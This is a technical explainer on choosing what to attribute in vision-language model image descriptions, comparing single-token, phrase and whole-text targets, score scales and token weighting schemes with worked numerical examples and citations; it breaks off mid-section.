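# Choosing what to attribute in free-form image descriptions: words, phrases, contrasts and text already written

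## What is being explained when a model describes an image?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and documents, and describe surroundings to users who cannot see them. The models sometimes name objects that are not in the picture, which is one reason researchers want to know which part of the image, if any, led the model to write a particular word. They usually use an attribution map, a heatmap that scores each region of the image by how much it contributed to a chosen output.

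Attribution maps come from work on image classifiers, which return one label per picture. A description, by contrast, can run to a hundred words, which the model writes in order, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. Anyone making a map therefore has to choose which part of the text it should explain, and two maps of the same description can differ simply because they explain different parts.

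### From image to text

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. The encoder typically cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The connecting layers convert these vectors into visual tokens, which have the format that the language model uses for text. In many models, the visual tokens are placed in the same sequence as the prompt's tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

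*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches in a 64 × 64 grid, then averages neighbours to shrink the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. Each token corresponds to a square 56 pixels wide, so a map over visual tokens can be no finer than that. The correspondence is also loose, because the encoder mixes information between patches before passing it to the language model. For example, a token from the middle of a plate may carry information about the table.

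In some current models, the image enters at more than one place. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes merging each 2 × 2 block of image features into one visual token, then adding features from three intermediate levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in the copy of a photograph sent to a single entry point, then asked the model for the object's colour. In the 8B and 32B sizes of Qwen3-VL, recolouring at the input changed 65–74% of the answers, and recolouring at the later entry points changed none. In the original DeepStack model, which has the same general design, the figures were 5% and 63%. In that model, a map computed over the input tokens alone could miss the features that determine a colour word. Covering pixels in the image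 avoids this problem because every entry point then receives the altered picture.

Suppose that someone gives a model a photograph with the prompt "Describe the image", and the model writes:

> A grey horse stands beside a wooden fence. The horse is eating from a blue bucket.

If every word and full stop counts as one token, the model took eighteen steps to write this text. At each step, it computes a logit, a raw score with no fixed range, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The model then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. The generated prefix is the text produced before a given step. When the model predicts "fence", the prefix is "A grey horse stands beside a wooden".

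Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the whole description. With $I$ for the image, $q$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ for the tokens of the description, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, write this factorisation as

$$p(y \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. The equation is the chain rule of probability and involves no approximation. The earlier tokens appear to the right of the bar in every factor (for the first token the list is empty), and there they have the same standing as the photograph: both are inputs to the prediction. So the image can bear on the word "bucket" by two routes. The visual tokens are available at that step, and so are sixteen tokens of text that the model wrote with the same visual tokens available.

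Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers mostly use the log-probability, the logarithm of a token's probability. It is zero when the token is certain and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. The log-probability of a description is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

### How later tokens read earlier ones

Attention moves information between tokens. At each layer, each position compares its query vector with the key vectors of the positions it may read, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average those positions' value vectors. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, studied this process in models answering the request "describe the image". A causal mask in these models lets each position read only itself and earlier positions. The visual tokens come first, so the prompt and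 the description can read the image. The visual tokens never read the description, so their internal vectors stay the same throughout generation.

That is why the software can compute keys and values once and keep them in the KV cache. It also adds the keys and values for each token the model generates, so the model can use those for "horse" in the first sentence when it generates the second.

Much of the evidence about descriptions relies on teacher forcing, which means scoring a fixed text token by token instead of letting the model write a new one. A researcher can then cover part of the photograph and measure how probable the *same* description would have been. Without teacher forcing, the model would write a different text for the altered image, and there would be no common word to compare. The fixed text need not come from the model, although *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues,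 2023) warns of limitations when it differs greatly from what the model would write on its own.

Attention knockout means blocking chosen tokens from attending to others and measuring how the output changes. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding minus infinity to the relevant attention scores before the softmax, so the blocked weights become zero and the remaining ones rescale to sum to one. The keys and values already in the cache don't change, so a knockout removes less than it may seem to. When Kaduri and colleagues cut every direct link from the visual tokens to the generated tokens, the model still wrote descriptions that named prominent objects. The prompt tokens had already taken in information about the image, and the generated tokens could still get it from them.

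### The number behind a map

An attribution method works out how a single number, called the attribution target, depends on each region of the image. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in this sense for text models, and its target is the summed log-probability of an entire answer.

An image classifier already computes a score for each class, which can serve as the number to explain. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), a widely used method for convolutional networks, starts from the score of one class before the softmax. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the scores for "cat" and "dog" give different maps. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that the number could instead come from "words from a caption", but they left the user to choose which words to use and how to combine them.

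An image description offers many scores to explain. A description of 100 tokens has 100 token scores. It also has 5,050 spans, counting every run of consecutive tokens from a single token to the full text, and each span has a summed score. Contrastive attribution explains the difference between the score of the chosen token and that of an alternative, called a foil. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the 100 positions give about ten million such differences. No one needs to explain all of these scores and differences, but each explanation would answer a slightly different question about the same photograph.

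Explaining even one word requires choosing a scale. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit of the selected word, while *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses its probability. The two scales can give different maps. For example, an image region that raises every logit in the vocabulary by the same amount will appear important in a map of the logit, even though it leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

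Methods for turning a target into a map fall into a few groups. Some use gradients, such as those of Selvaraju and colleagues and Bousselham and colleagues. Others use attention weights. Masking methods, such as that of Chen and colleagues, remove or restore parts of the image. Another group projects visual tokens onto the vocabulary. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) applied this projection to LLaVA 1.5, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) base their maps on it in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*.

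Choosing a family of attribution methods still leaves the target to be chosen. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that each generation step is a classification over the vocabulary, so any attribution method made for classifiers can explain it. The Inseq library of Sarti and colleagues lists attribution methods separately from the scores they can explain, which include a token's probability, the entropy of the whole prediction and the difference between two candidate outputs. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes a tool in which the user either accepts the model's most likely output as the target or types in a different text. The same masking procedure can therefore produce separate maps for "horse", for the whole first sentence and for "horse" as against "donkey". Two published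 heatmaps may disagree because their targets differ, so it is worth comparing the targets before blaming the methods.

The separation is clearest for gradients and masking, which start from an output number. Attention weights do not start from one; they belong to a position in the text, whatever word the model then chooses there. Projection onto the vocabulary reads words from the visual tokens. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the visual tokens of a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. Because of the causal mask, these readings depend on the image alone, so the raw projected map for "horse" is identical at both places where the word occurs in the description above, even though the second prediction had a very different basis.

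### One description, two difficulties

A map can explain a whole description or only part of it. For the caption "A cat is perched on a banana tree with green bananas and leaves", Chen and colleagues show one map for the sentence and separate maps for the cat and the bananas. Their method accepts any selection of tokens as its target. For the horse description, summing all eighteen tokens puts the horse, the fence and the bucket into a single map. The sum also includes full stops and function words such as "a" and "from", which are largely predictable from grammar without the photograph. Targeting a single token avoids this mixture but may be too narrow. "Grey" and "horse" are about the same animal but can produce different maps, while "beside" describes a relation between two objects and has no obvious region of its own.

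The other difficulty is attributing the second "horse". In an invented example, a model under teacher forcing gives the first "horse" a probability of 0.90 with the photograph and 0.05 with a blank image, a drop of 2.9 in log-probability. For the second "horse", the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.65, a drop of 0.2. By this measure, the photograph mattered about fourteen times as much for the first mention as for the second, although both refer to the same animal in the same pixels. This happens because the prefix already contains "A grey horse" by the second mention, so a model could make a good guess after "The" even without an image. The calculation holds the prefix fixed, so it measures only the image's direct effect. A total effect would also include the image's effect on the earlier text. If the model wrote freely from a blank image, it would probably never mention a horse.

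Osaka and colleagues had models count coloured objects in synthetic scenes. They found that blocking access to the image reduced accuracy if it happened before the model had written down the colours it needed, but had a smaller effect afterwards.

Whether the low score for the second "horse" is a fault in the map depends on what the map is for. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a text model that has written "Le chien est" and is about to write "noir". Those three words help predict the next one, so a method that credits them is correct about the local prediction. It is less useful to someone who wants to trace "noir" to its source in the prompt, the token "black". A reader checking an image description usually wants to know whether the photograph contains a horse and where, and crediting the model's earlier text does little to answer that.

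Researchers disagree about how to handle the influence of earlier words. Li and colleagues treat it as interference, having seen the map for "fork" light up around a plate that the caption had already mentioned. To explain "bucket", they would subtract a weighted mix of the maps for earlier words such as "eating". The subtraction skips earlier copies of the word being explained, so the first "horse" would not count against the second, though other earlier words still could. Yuan and colleagues instead treat earlier words as carriers of visual evidence and trace their influence back to the image, so they would credit the image with evidence that reached "bucket" through words such as "eating".

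## What does a heatmap for a single word show?

A heatmap for a single word explains one score at one generation step, with the generated prefix held fixed. The score can be the token's logit, log-probability or probability, and the token may be only a fragment of the word. Subtracting the influence of earlier words, or tracing that influence back to the image, requires this map first.

### Three scores for the same token

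Suppose a model is about to write "horse", and "pony" is the only likely alternative. With the animal's legs covered, the logits are 5 for "horse" and 3 for "pony", which gives "horse" a probability of 0.88. Uncovering the legs raises the logits to 6 and 5.5, but the probability of "horse" falls to 0.62 because the logit for "pony" rose more. A logit map would mark the legs as evidence for "horse", while a probability map would mark them as evidence against it. This is because the logit map shows which parts of the picture suggest a horse, even if they suggest a pony more, while the probability map shows which parts make "horse" more likely relative to "pony".

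The gradients make the difference explicit. Let $z_c$ be the logit of the target token $c$, $p_j$ the probability of token $j$, and $\nabla$ the gradient with respect to the image. Then

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j, \qquad \nabla p_c = p_c \, \nabla \log p_c .$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the logit's gradient minus the average logit gradient over the whole vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability. The gradient of the probability is the log-probability's gradient multiplied by $p_c$, which is the same for every region. If the software then rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, the two maps are identical. Consistent with this, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) reports that in preliminary tests on image classifiers, the two gradients gave maps that looked the same, with few exceptions.

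The heatmaps for log-probability and probability can differ when a method takes larger steps. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients while the input moves from a blank baseline to its real value. The factor $p_c$ changes along the way, so the probability version gives more weight to the stretch where the word is already likely. When a method instead covers one image region at a time, log-probability and probability always rank the regions in the same order, though the logit may not. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* includes the score in what an attribution claim must specify, since two explanations of the same output can use different scores.

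Attributing a log-probability becomes a problem when the model is almost certain of the target. If only the target's logit moves, the log-probability changes at a rate of $1 - p_c$, which is then close to zero. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a token that goes from 99% to 99.9999%. Its logit has to rise by 9.22, but its log-probability rises by only 0.01 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm). Probability also responds unevenly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that adding 2 to a logit can add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting point. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) had already found gradients in a small language model so tiny that they were hard to interpret. For the word "than", the plain gradient gave the preceding "more" a slightly negative score, while integrated gradients attributed the prediction to it.

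One remedy is to explain the log-odds,

$$\log \frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j},$$

which compares the target with all its rivals together. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a work on tracing outputs to training examples, shows that the gradient of this score with respect to the logits stays away from zero even as $p_c$ approaches 1. For a single heatmap the gain is modest, because the log-probability's gradient is just $1-p_c$ times the log-odds gradient, and rescaling removes the factor. It matters more when someone compares or adds up maps of different words. Rescaling also has a cost: a word that the image barely affected can get a map as vivid as one that the image decided. It is therefore worth printing the total change in log-probability beside the picture.

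*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice answers, notes that a logit can reveal a component that pushes an answer below average. After the softmax, that answer and an average one may both have probabilities near zero. But probabilities separate a change specific to the answer from a shift across the whole vocabulary, so the study used both measures. The choice of measure can also change where an effect appears to be. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) copied internal activations from one run of GPT-2 XL to another and found that probability put more weight on the last token of a fact's subject than logit difference did.

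### Words in several pieces

Tokenizers split many words into fragments, and each fragment has its own score. In an invented example, a tokenizer splits "giraffe" into "gir" and "affe". The probability of "gir" is 0.60 with the photograph and 0.001 without it, a drop of 6.4 nats in log-probability. Once the text contains "gir", "affe" is almost certain to follow, so its probability is 0.999 with the photograph and 0.99 without it, a drop of only 0.01 nats. The model picked the animal at "gir", so a heatmap for "affe" mainly explains how the model completed the word.

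The first piece doesn't always determine the word. If the tokenizer splits both "snowboard" and "snowman" after "snow", the second piece distinguishes them.

Evaluations usually avoid this issue. Li and colleagues compare each piece's map with a hand-drawn mask of the object and keep the best result. Their score, Obj-IoU, is the area where the thresholded map and the mask overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) follows the same rule, then uses the winning piece for its other overlap scores and its illustrations. But picking that piece requires the mask, which someone with a new photograph doesn't have. The rule also gives words with more pieces more chances to score well. If each piece had an independent 30% chance of a good map, a one-piece word would succeed 30% of the time and a three-piece word 66%. Real pieces aren't independent,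 but the bias still favors words with more pieces. The final score also doesn't show whether the good map came from the piece that decided the word or from a leftover bit of spelling.

Other rules have different side effects. For class names of several tokens, Wahba and colleagues scale each token's map to the same total and add them, so "affe" counts as much as "gir". Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, multiply the probabilities of a word's $L$ tokens and take the $L$-th root. If an intervention halves the probability of the first token and leaves the rest unchanged, a one-token word loses 50%, a two-token word 29% and a three-token word 21%. The root keeps long answers comparable, as they intended, but comparisons between single words partly reflect how the tokenizer splits them.

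### Should "a" have an empty map?

Nobody can draw a mask for a function word like "the". Li and colleagues assume that such words can't be read from the image, so a good map for them should be blank. To compute Func-IoU, they average the brightness thresholds of the noun maps in the same image, then measure what share of the function word's map stays below that average. A method that never highlights anything would get a perfect Func-IoU, so they take the harmonic mean of Func-IoU and Obj-IoU.

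This assumption strongly affects their results. On OpenPSG, a set of images with annotated objects and relations, their method raised Obj-IoU from 22.9 to 26.3 over a baseline, and Func-IoU from 48.6 to 93.0. The combined score rose by 9.8 points, from 31.2 to 41.0. If Obj-IoU had not changed, the emptier function-word maps would still have raised the combined score by 5.6 points. If function words do draw on the image, more than half of the improvement comes from emptying maps that should not be empty.

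Wahba and colleagues argue that they do. One of their examples is a caption about a woman in a green vest who "leads a horse". Their map for the "a" in that phrase highlights the horse, which the model has not yet named. They call this look-ahead grounding. Grammar alone makes it plausible, because a model that writes "a" has already ruled out "two", and it must have some information about the next word to choose between "a" and "an".

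Their maps come from attention heads, the attention units that run in parallel in each layer. For every word, the method estimates how far the word's logit would fall if a head could no longer attend to the visual tokens that support the word. It computes this logit at the head's own layer by applying the model's final projection to the intermediate vector. It then merges the gradient maps of the top-ranked heads. For object words in captions, it keeps around 57 to 71 heads on average, out of more than a thousand.

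To test look-ahead grounding, the researchers devised two metrics. Function-Word Perturbation (FWP) covers the image cells that rank highest in a function word's map and measures the damage to the noun that the word introduces. It then subtracts the average damage from covering the cells that *other* function words in the caption select:

$$\mathrm{FWP}(b) = \operatorname{mean}_{w}\big[\, d(n, w) - \operatorname{mean}_{v \neq w} d(n, v) \,\big], \qquad d(n, w) = \log p(n \mid I) - \log p(n \mid I_w).$$

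Here $n$ is the noun that the function word $w$ introduces, and $v$ ranges over the other function words that introduce objects in the same caption. $I_w$ is the image after replacing the fraction $b$ of cells ranked highest in the map of $w$ with a uniform average colour. Both probabilities also depend on the prefix, which stays the same.

In "A grey horse stands beside a wooden fence", "A" introduces the horse. Both "beside" and the second "a" introduce the fence, but only the earlier of the two counts in FWP-AUC. Suppose covering the top 20% of cells in the map for "beside" cuts the probability of "fence" from 0.60 to 0.20, a drop of 1.10 nats, while covering the top 20% for "A" cuts it to 0.50, a drop of 0.18. The difference is 0.92. FWP-AUC averages this difference over covered fractions from 0 to 90%, so a method that gave every word the same map would score zero.

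Function-Word Segmentation (FWS) needs no intervention. It takes the overlap between the function word's map and the mask of the object it introduces, and subtracts the average overlap with the other objects the caption introduces.

Six models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, captioned each PASCAL VOC validation photograph in one sentence. The researchers kept captions that mentioned at least two annotated objects, and used only the first mention of each object, which left 2,984 nouns. Their method scored an FWP-AUC of 0.52 nats, against 0.35 for the best baseline, Grad-CAM (95% interval for the difference, 0.06 to 0.27). A score of 0.52 means that covering a function word's own region typically left the noun about 40% less likely than covering another function word's region did. Every other method they tested also scored above zero on average, so the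 effect doesn't depend on their way of drawing maps. It does vary between models, and on LLaVA-1.5 their method scored only 0.19, while an older method, Chefer-CAM, scored 0.32.

A function word's map leans only slightly towards the object named next. The FWS result was 2.68 percentage points, against 1.22 for the best baseline, while the same method's maps for object nouns overlap their objects by about 22 points on average.

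FWP shows that the map for "a" highlights the object, but it gives weaker evidence that the model needed the object to write "a". Covering the highlighted cells also lowered the function word's own log-probability, by an average of 1.57 calculated in the same way, but this test has no control that covers another function word's region. The averages also give equal weight to articles, prepositions, conjunctions and numerals. A model has to look at the things it is counting to write "three", so the averages may overstate the effect for "a".

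Li and colleagues leave prepositions and numerals out of their list of function words because these express location and quantity, so they never penalise a map for "on" or "three". The disagreement with them is therefore limited to articles and conjunctions, and even there the two methods measure different things. Their raw maps depend only on the image and the word, so every "a" in a description starts with the same map. These maps can differ only after a later step, which subtracts the maps of earlier words. An empty map from this procedure is poor evidence that the model ignored the image when it wrote the word.

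Li and colleagues also say that their scores measure plausibility to a human viewer, and they reject masking tests because a masked image makes the model write different text. Teacher forcing, which Wahba and colleagues use, avoids this problem. When combining maps, Bousselham and colleagues give less weight to tokens that depend little on the image.

### A map can fit the object and miss the cause

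To test whether a map that neatly outlines the object is also a good explanation, Wahba and colleagues chose attention heads in several ways, blocked each chosen set from the whole image, and measured how far the word's final log-probability fell. Blocking the heads chosen by their own method lowered it by 0.21 to 0.88 nats on PASCAL VOC and by 0.53 to 1.75 nats on COCO, a larger collection of everyday photographs. Blocking random sets of the same size changed it by at most 0.04 nats.

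Two of the rival selections used the true object masks. One favoured heads whose gradient maps fell inside the object, and the other favoured heads that attended to it most. Blocking either selection had at most 37% of the effect of blocking the researchers' own. Yet maps built from 64 heads of the first kind fitted the objects better than the researchers' did, with an Obj-IoU of 41.3 against 36.7. Heads that attended to the object most gave maps no better than random heads did, at 16.7 against 17.5. The blocking test somewhat favours the researchers' method, which picks heads by estimating the effect of blocking them. Unlike the estimate, though, the test blocks all the heads together and measures the model's final output.

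When the researchers ranked heads by the exact fall in the final log-probability instead of the logit at the head's own layer, Obj-IoU dropped by 7.8 to 16.1 points. They conclude that the final log-probability does not necessarily show where a head reads its evidence. But the comparison changed both the scale and the depth of the measurement. Later layers may make up for a blocked head, which would hide its contribution from the final score. Heads with little influence can also produce well-fitting maps, so a lower Obj-IoU doesn't prove that a ranking is worse at finding causes.

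Different overlap scores can rank the same methods differently. On 150 PASCAL VOC images, Wahba and colleagues compared their method with the masking search of Chen and colleagues, which looks for regions that are enough to produce the word. For Qwen3-VL, the brightest point of the map fell inside the object for 68% of words with the masking search and 38% with Wahba and colleagues' method. But the latter's maps covered the object better, with an Obj-IoU of 29.1 against 13.5. A small patch such as a horse's head may be enough for the model to write "horse", and a map of that patch would be correct but score badly against an outline of the whole animal.

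### Words that depend on the image without naming anything

Saporita and colleagues took a different approach and asked how much each word depends on the image at all, without drawing a map. They stopped the text tokens before the last position from reading the visual tokens, in windows of nine layers, and recorded how far the probability of the original word fell. The captions came from 2,000 COCO images, and the comparison covers only frequent words. Some of the largest and smallest drops were:

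| Model | Large drops | Small drops |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | "that" 82%, "another" 70%, "near" 55% | "food" 1%, "of" 2%, "a" 10% |
| LLaMA 3.2-Vision | "showcasing" 79%, "setting" 79%, "situated" 64% | "image" 0.3%, "of" 4%, "a" 10% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | "while" 66%, "setting" 65%, "next" 53% | "image" 0.6%, "of" 5%, "are" 7% |

In step-by-step answers about charts, procedural words such as "examine" and "first" lost 62–77% in some models. Saporita and colleagues conclude that relational and procedural words are strongly grounded in the image, while articles, pronouns and prepositions come from language habits. Their own figures for "near" complicate the claim about prepositions. Nouns don't always depend on the image either. "Food" mostly appears in stock phrases such as "a plate of food", where the preceding words make it easy to predict.

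The 10% for "a" is compatible with look-ahead grounding, because the intervention still let the predicting position take information directly from the image, which is the route Wahba and colleagues study. Saturation also affects the table. If an intervention lowers a word's logit by 2 and leaves its rivals alone, a word at 0.20 loses 84% of its probability, but a word at 0.99 loses only 6%. "Of" is nearly certain after "a plate", so a similar drop in its logit would lower its probability only slightly. "While" is less predictable because it opens a clause that the model could easily have left out. Part of the gap between the two columns may therefore reflect how predictable the words were, and comparing log-odds would have been fairer.

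A large drop for "while" probably means that the model detected a second thing worth mentioning, not that some patch of the image depicts "while". A heatmap for such a word would likely spread over several objects, and an evaluation with object masks couldn't grade it.

### Picking the token to explain

To locate the named object, the right target is usually the first piece of the noun. Maps for function words also favour the object, but too weakly to replace the noun's map. If several likely words share the noun's first piece, the first piece that differs between them is a better target. In Arabic, the noun is harder to separate from the word before it, because the article is a prefix on the noun and may itself be the first piece.

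A noun is a poor target when the preceding text already makes it predictable. In "a plate of food", the model made most of its choice at "plate", so a map for "food" would explain a prediction that was already nearly certain. Scoring the same caption with and without the image helps to find such cases. The token whose log-probability falls most when the image is removed is a good candidate for where the picture mattered.

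The token before the noun, such as "three" or "on", is the better target for questions about number or position, and about why the model mentioned another object at all. Wahba and colleagues give the example of a LLaVA-1.5 caption, "a pie tin with a knife in it", for a photograph that contains scissors and no knife. Their map for "knife" lies on the scissors, which suggests that the model misnamed a real object. But the model could have ended the sentence before "with", and once it wrote that word, the caption had to mention something else. A map for "with" would therefore show more about why the caption mentions a second object.

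## How can a phrase or a whole description be explained at once?

Picking a single token requires a guess about where in the phrase the image made its difference. A target that covers the whole phrase makes the guess unnecessary. For a span, the natural target is the log-probability of the span given everything before it. If the span runs from position $a$ to position $b$, the chain rule gives

$$\log p(y_{a:b} \mid I, q, y_{<a}) = \sum_{t=a}^{b} \log p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}).$$

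Each term is conditioned on all the earlier text, as in the formula for a whole description. With teacher forcing, the model scores all positions together, so one pass gives every term.

In an invented example, a model describes a street and writes "fire hydrant", with one token for each word. A researcher then covers the hydrant and scores the same two words again:

| Text scored | Probability with the image | Probability with the hydrant covered | Loss in nats |
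|---|---|---|---|
| "fire" | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| "hydrant", after "fire" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "fire hydrant" | 0.57 | 0.027 | 3.05 |

"Hydrant" names the object but accounts for only 0.05 of the 3.05 nats, because once the text contains "fire", the model can predict "hydrant" almost as well without the picture. A map for "hydrant" alone would miss about 98% of the image's effect.

The first word doesn't always matter most, though. If a fire engine stands behind the hydrant, covering the hydrant might lower "fire" only from 0.60 to 0.55, since the engine also makes that word likely, while "hydrant" falls from 0.95 to 0.10. The loss is then 0.09 nats for "fire" and 2.25 for "hydrant". The span score measures the effect in both photographs without anyone having to know in advance which token will show it.

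### Adding scores is different from adding heatmaps

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the gradient of the span's log-probability is

$$\nabla \log p(y_{a:b} \mid I, q, y_{<a}) = \sum_{t=a}^{b} \nabla \log p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}).$$

This also saves computation, because one backward pass gives the gradient for a whole 100-token description, while separate maps would need 100 passes. With masking, too, the span's loss for any one mask is the sum of its tokens' losses, as in the table above.

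Shapley values can also be added across output tokens. They divide a score among the parts of the input by averaging what each part contributes in combination with different sets of the others. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) used this additivity to compare their method for text models with a tool that explains one output token at a time. They summed the tool's scores over all the output tokens, which is equivalent to explaining the summed log-probability.

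The equality breaks when software rescales each token's map before combining them. Suppose that covering the pavement in the first photograph costs "fire" 0.30 nats and "hydrant" 0.10, and that covering the sky changes nothing:

| Region covered | Loss for "fire" | Loss for "hydrant" | Loss for the phrase | Phrase map, rescaled to 0–1 | Average of the two rescaled word maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
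| Hydrant | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Pavement | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map for "hydrant" is faint everywhere, but rescaling raises its brightest region, the pavement, to 1. The pavement looks 73% as important as the hydrant in the averaged map, compared with 13% in the map of the joint score.

Clipping, which many gradient methods use to discard negative values, has a similar effect. If a region raises one word's log-probability by 1 nat and lowers another's by 1 nat, the clipped maps add up to 1 nat for that region, although its true effect on the phrase is zero.

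Some methods have no simple sum to fall back on. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score the influence of an input token $x_i$ on one target token $x_T$ in a text model as

$$\mathrm{Attr}(x_i \to x_T) = M_T[i]\,\big(\beta\, S_i^{(T)} + \gamma\, \mathcal{I}(x_i \to x_T)\big).$$

Here $M_T[i]$ is the share of attention flow that reaches the target from $x_i$, $S_i^{(T)}$ measures the curvature of the target's log-probability, and $\mathcal{I}$ measures how much the predicted distribution changes without $x_i$. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance. The scores for two target tokens do not add up to the score of their joint log-probability, because $M_T$ sums to one for every target and $S$ uses absolute values. Pramanik and colleagues explain only the first token of each answer in their own question-answering dataset.

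### How much should each token count?

The joint log-probability gives every token a weight of one, so the sum for a long description includes many full stops and articles. These tokens do less harm than one might expect from their number, because a token whose probability stays the same under every mask only adds a constant to the score, which cancels out when the researcher compares masks. Averaging rescaled maps does not cancel out the influence of such tokens.

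Length normalisation divides the sum by the number of tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this average as their target when they have access to a model's probabilities. For a fixed span, it leaves the rescaled map unchanged because it divides every region's score by the same number. It matters when comparing spans of different lengths, because the total measures how much the whole phrase depends on the image, while the average measures that dependence per token. "Fire hydrant" loses 3.05 nats in total, or 1.53 per token. If the four extra words in "a fire hydrant on the pavement" together lose 0.40 nats, the longer phrase loses 3.45 in total but only 0.58 per token.

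Other methods try to give more weight to tokens that depend on the picture. For each token, Bousselham and colleagues take the gradient of its logit with respect to the attention weights at every layer. The token's weight in the final map is

$$\delta^t = \max\big(0,\; g^t_{\text{image}} - g^t_{\text{text}}\big),$$

where $g^t_{\text{image}}$ is the largest gradient for any attention weight on a visual token, and $g^t_{\text{text}}$ the largest for any attention weight on the prompt or the earlier answer. They rescale each token's map to run from 0 to 1, multiply it by $\delta^t$ and add the results. The rescaling removes the differences in strength between the maps, so $\delta^t$ has to restore them.

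In one cluttered photograph, the model wrote "suitcase" in two pieces, "suit" and "case". The map for "suit" covered the suitcases, while "case" received a weight of about zero. The rule would probably also give "hydrant" a weight of about zero when it follows "fire".

To test the weighting, the researchers built PascalVOC-QA, a set of template answers such as "I see a bus as well as a car". Because they wrote the templates, they knew which tokens were object names and which were filler. They measured the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the weight on object names with the weight on filler on a logarithmic scale. On LLaVA-1.5, combining the token weight with a separate filter that favours attention heads focused on the image raised the ratio from 9.16 to 96.12. The token weight alone reached 89.29 and the head filter alone 16.84, so most of the gain came from the token weight.

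A rule that can set filler to exactly zero will score very high on such a ratio. Another of their measures, the share of the explanation that falls on the annotated content, is easier to interpret and rose from 45% to 95%. But the test covers only a few fixed connecting phrases, and its labels assume that filler does not depend on the image. Look-ahead grounding challenges that assumption, since the map for "a" can already favour the bus.

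The subtraction also compares the image with the text instead of measuring the image's effect. A token with gradients of 0.50 for the image and 0.60 for the text gets no weight, even though the image may have changed the token's probability a lot. A token with gradients of 0.10 for the image and 0.05 for the text keeps some weight.

Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, uses the prompt and the model's confidence. The method combines attention weights with their gradients across layers to score how relevant every earlier token is to each generated token. The weight of generated token $t$ in the image map is then

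$$\beta_t = \frac{p_t\, a_t}{\sum_k p_k\, a_k},$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability and $a_t$ its average relevance score for the prompt's tokens. Function words keep their place in the image map. Shen moves their weight to neighbouring content words only when colouring the words of the response for display, and argues that they "carry decisive importance in autoregressive predictions" and often have clean maps.

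Shen tested this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on VQA-HAT, a collection of questions about photographs with records of where people looked to answer them. The main score is how many standard deviations the map is above its own average at the places people looked at most. It was 1.01 with both token weights, 0.78 without them and 0.59 for the best competing method, which averaged its token maps equally, so the token weights accounted for a little over half of the lead. Shen did not repeat the comparison with and without token weights for the deletion test, which measures how fast the answer's probability falls as the highlighted patches are removed.

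The weights suit the questions in VQA-HAT better than free description, because a question such as "What is in the dishes?" names something for the answer to be relevant to and "Describe the image" does not. Weighting by confidence can also favor the wrong word. If "fire" and "hydrant" were equally relevant to the prompt, their probabilities of 0.60 and 0.95 would give "hydrant" 61% of the weight, although almost all of the image's effect was on "fire".

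The comparison with and without the image, which helps to pick a single token, can also pick several. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, replace the photograph $I$ with a fully blurred copy $\tilde I$ and compute, for each token,

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \log p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde I, q, y_{<t}).$$

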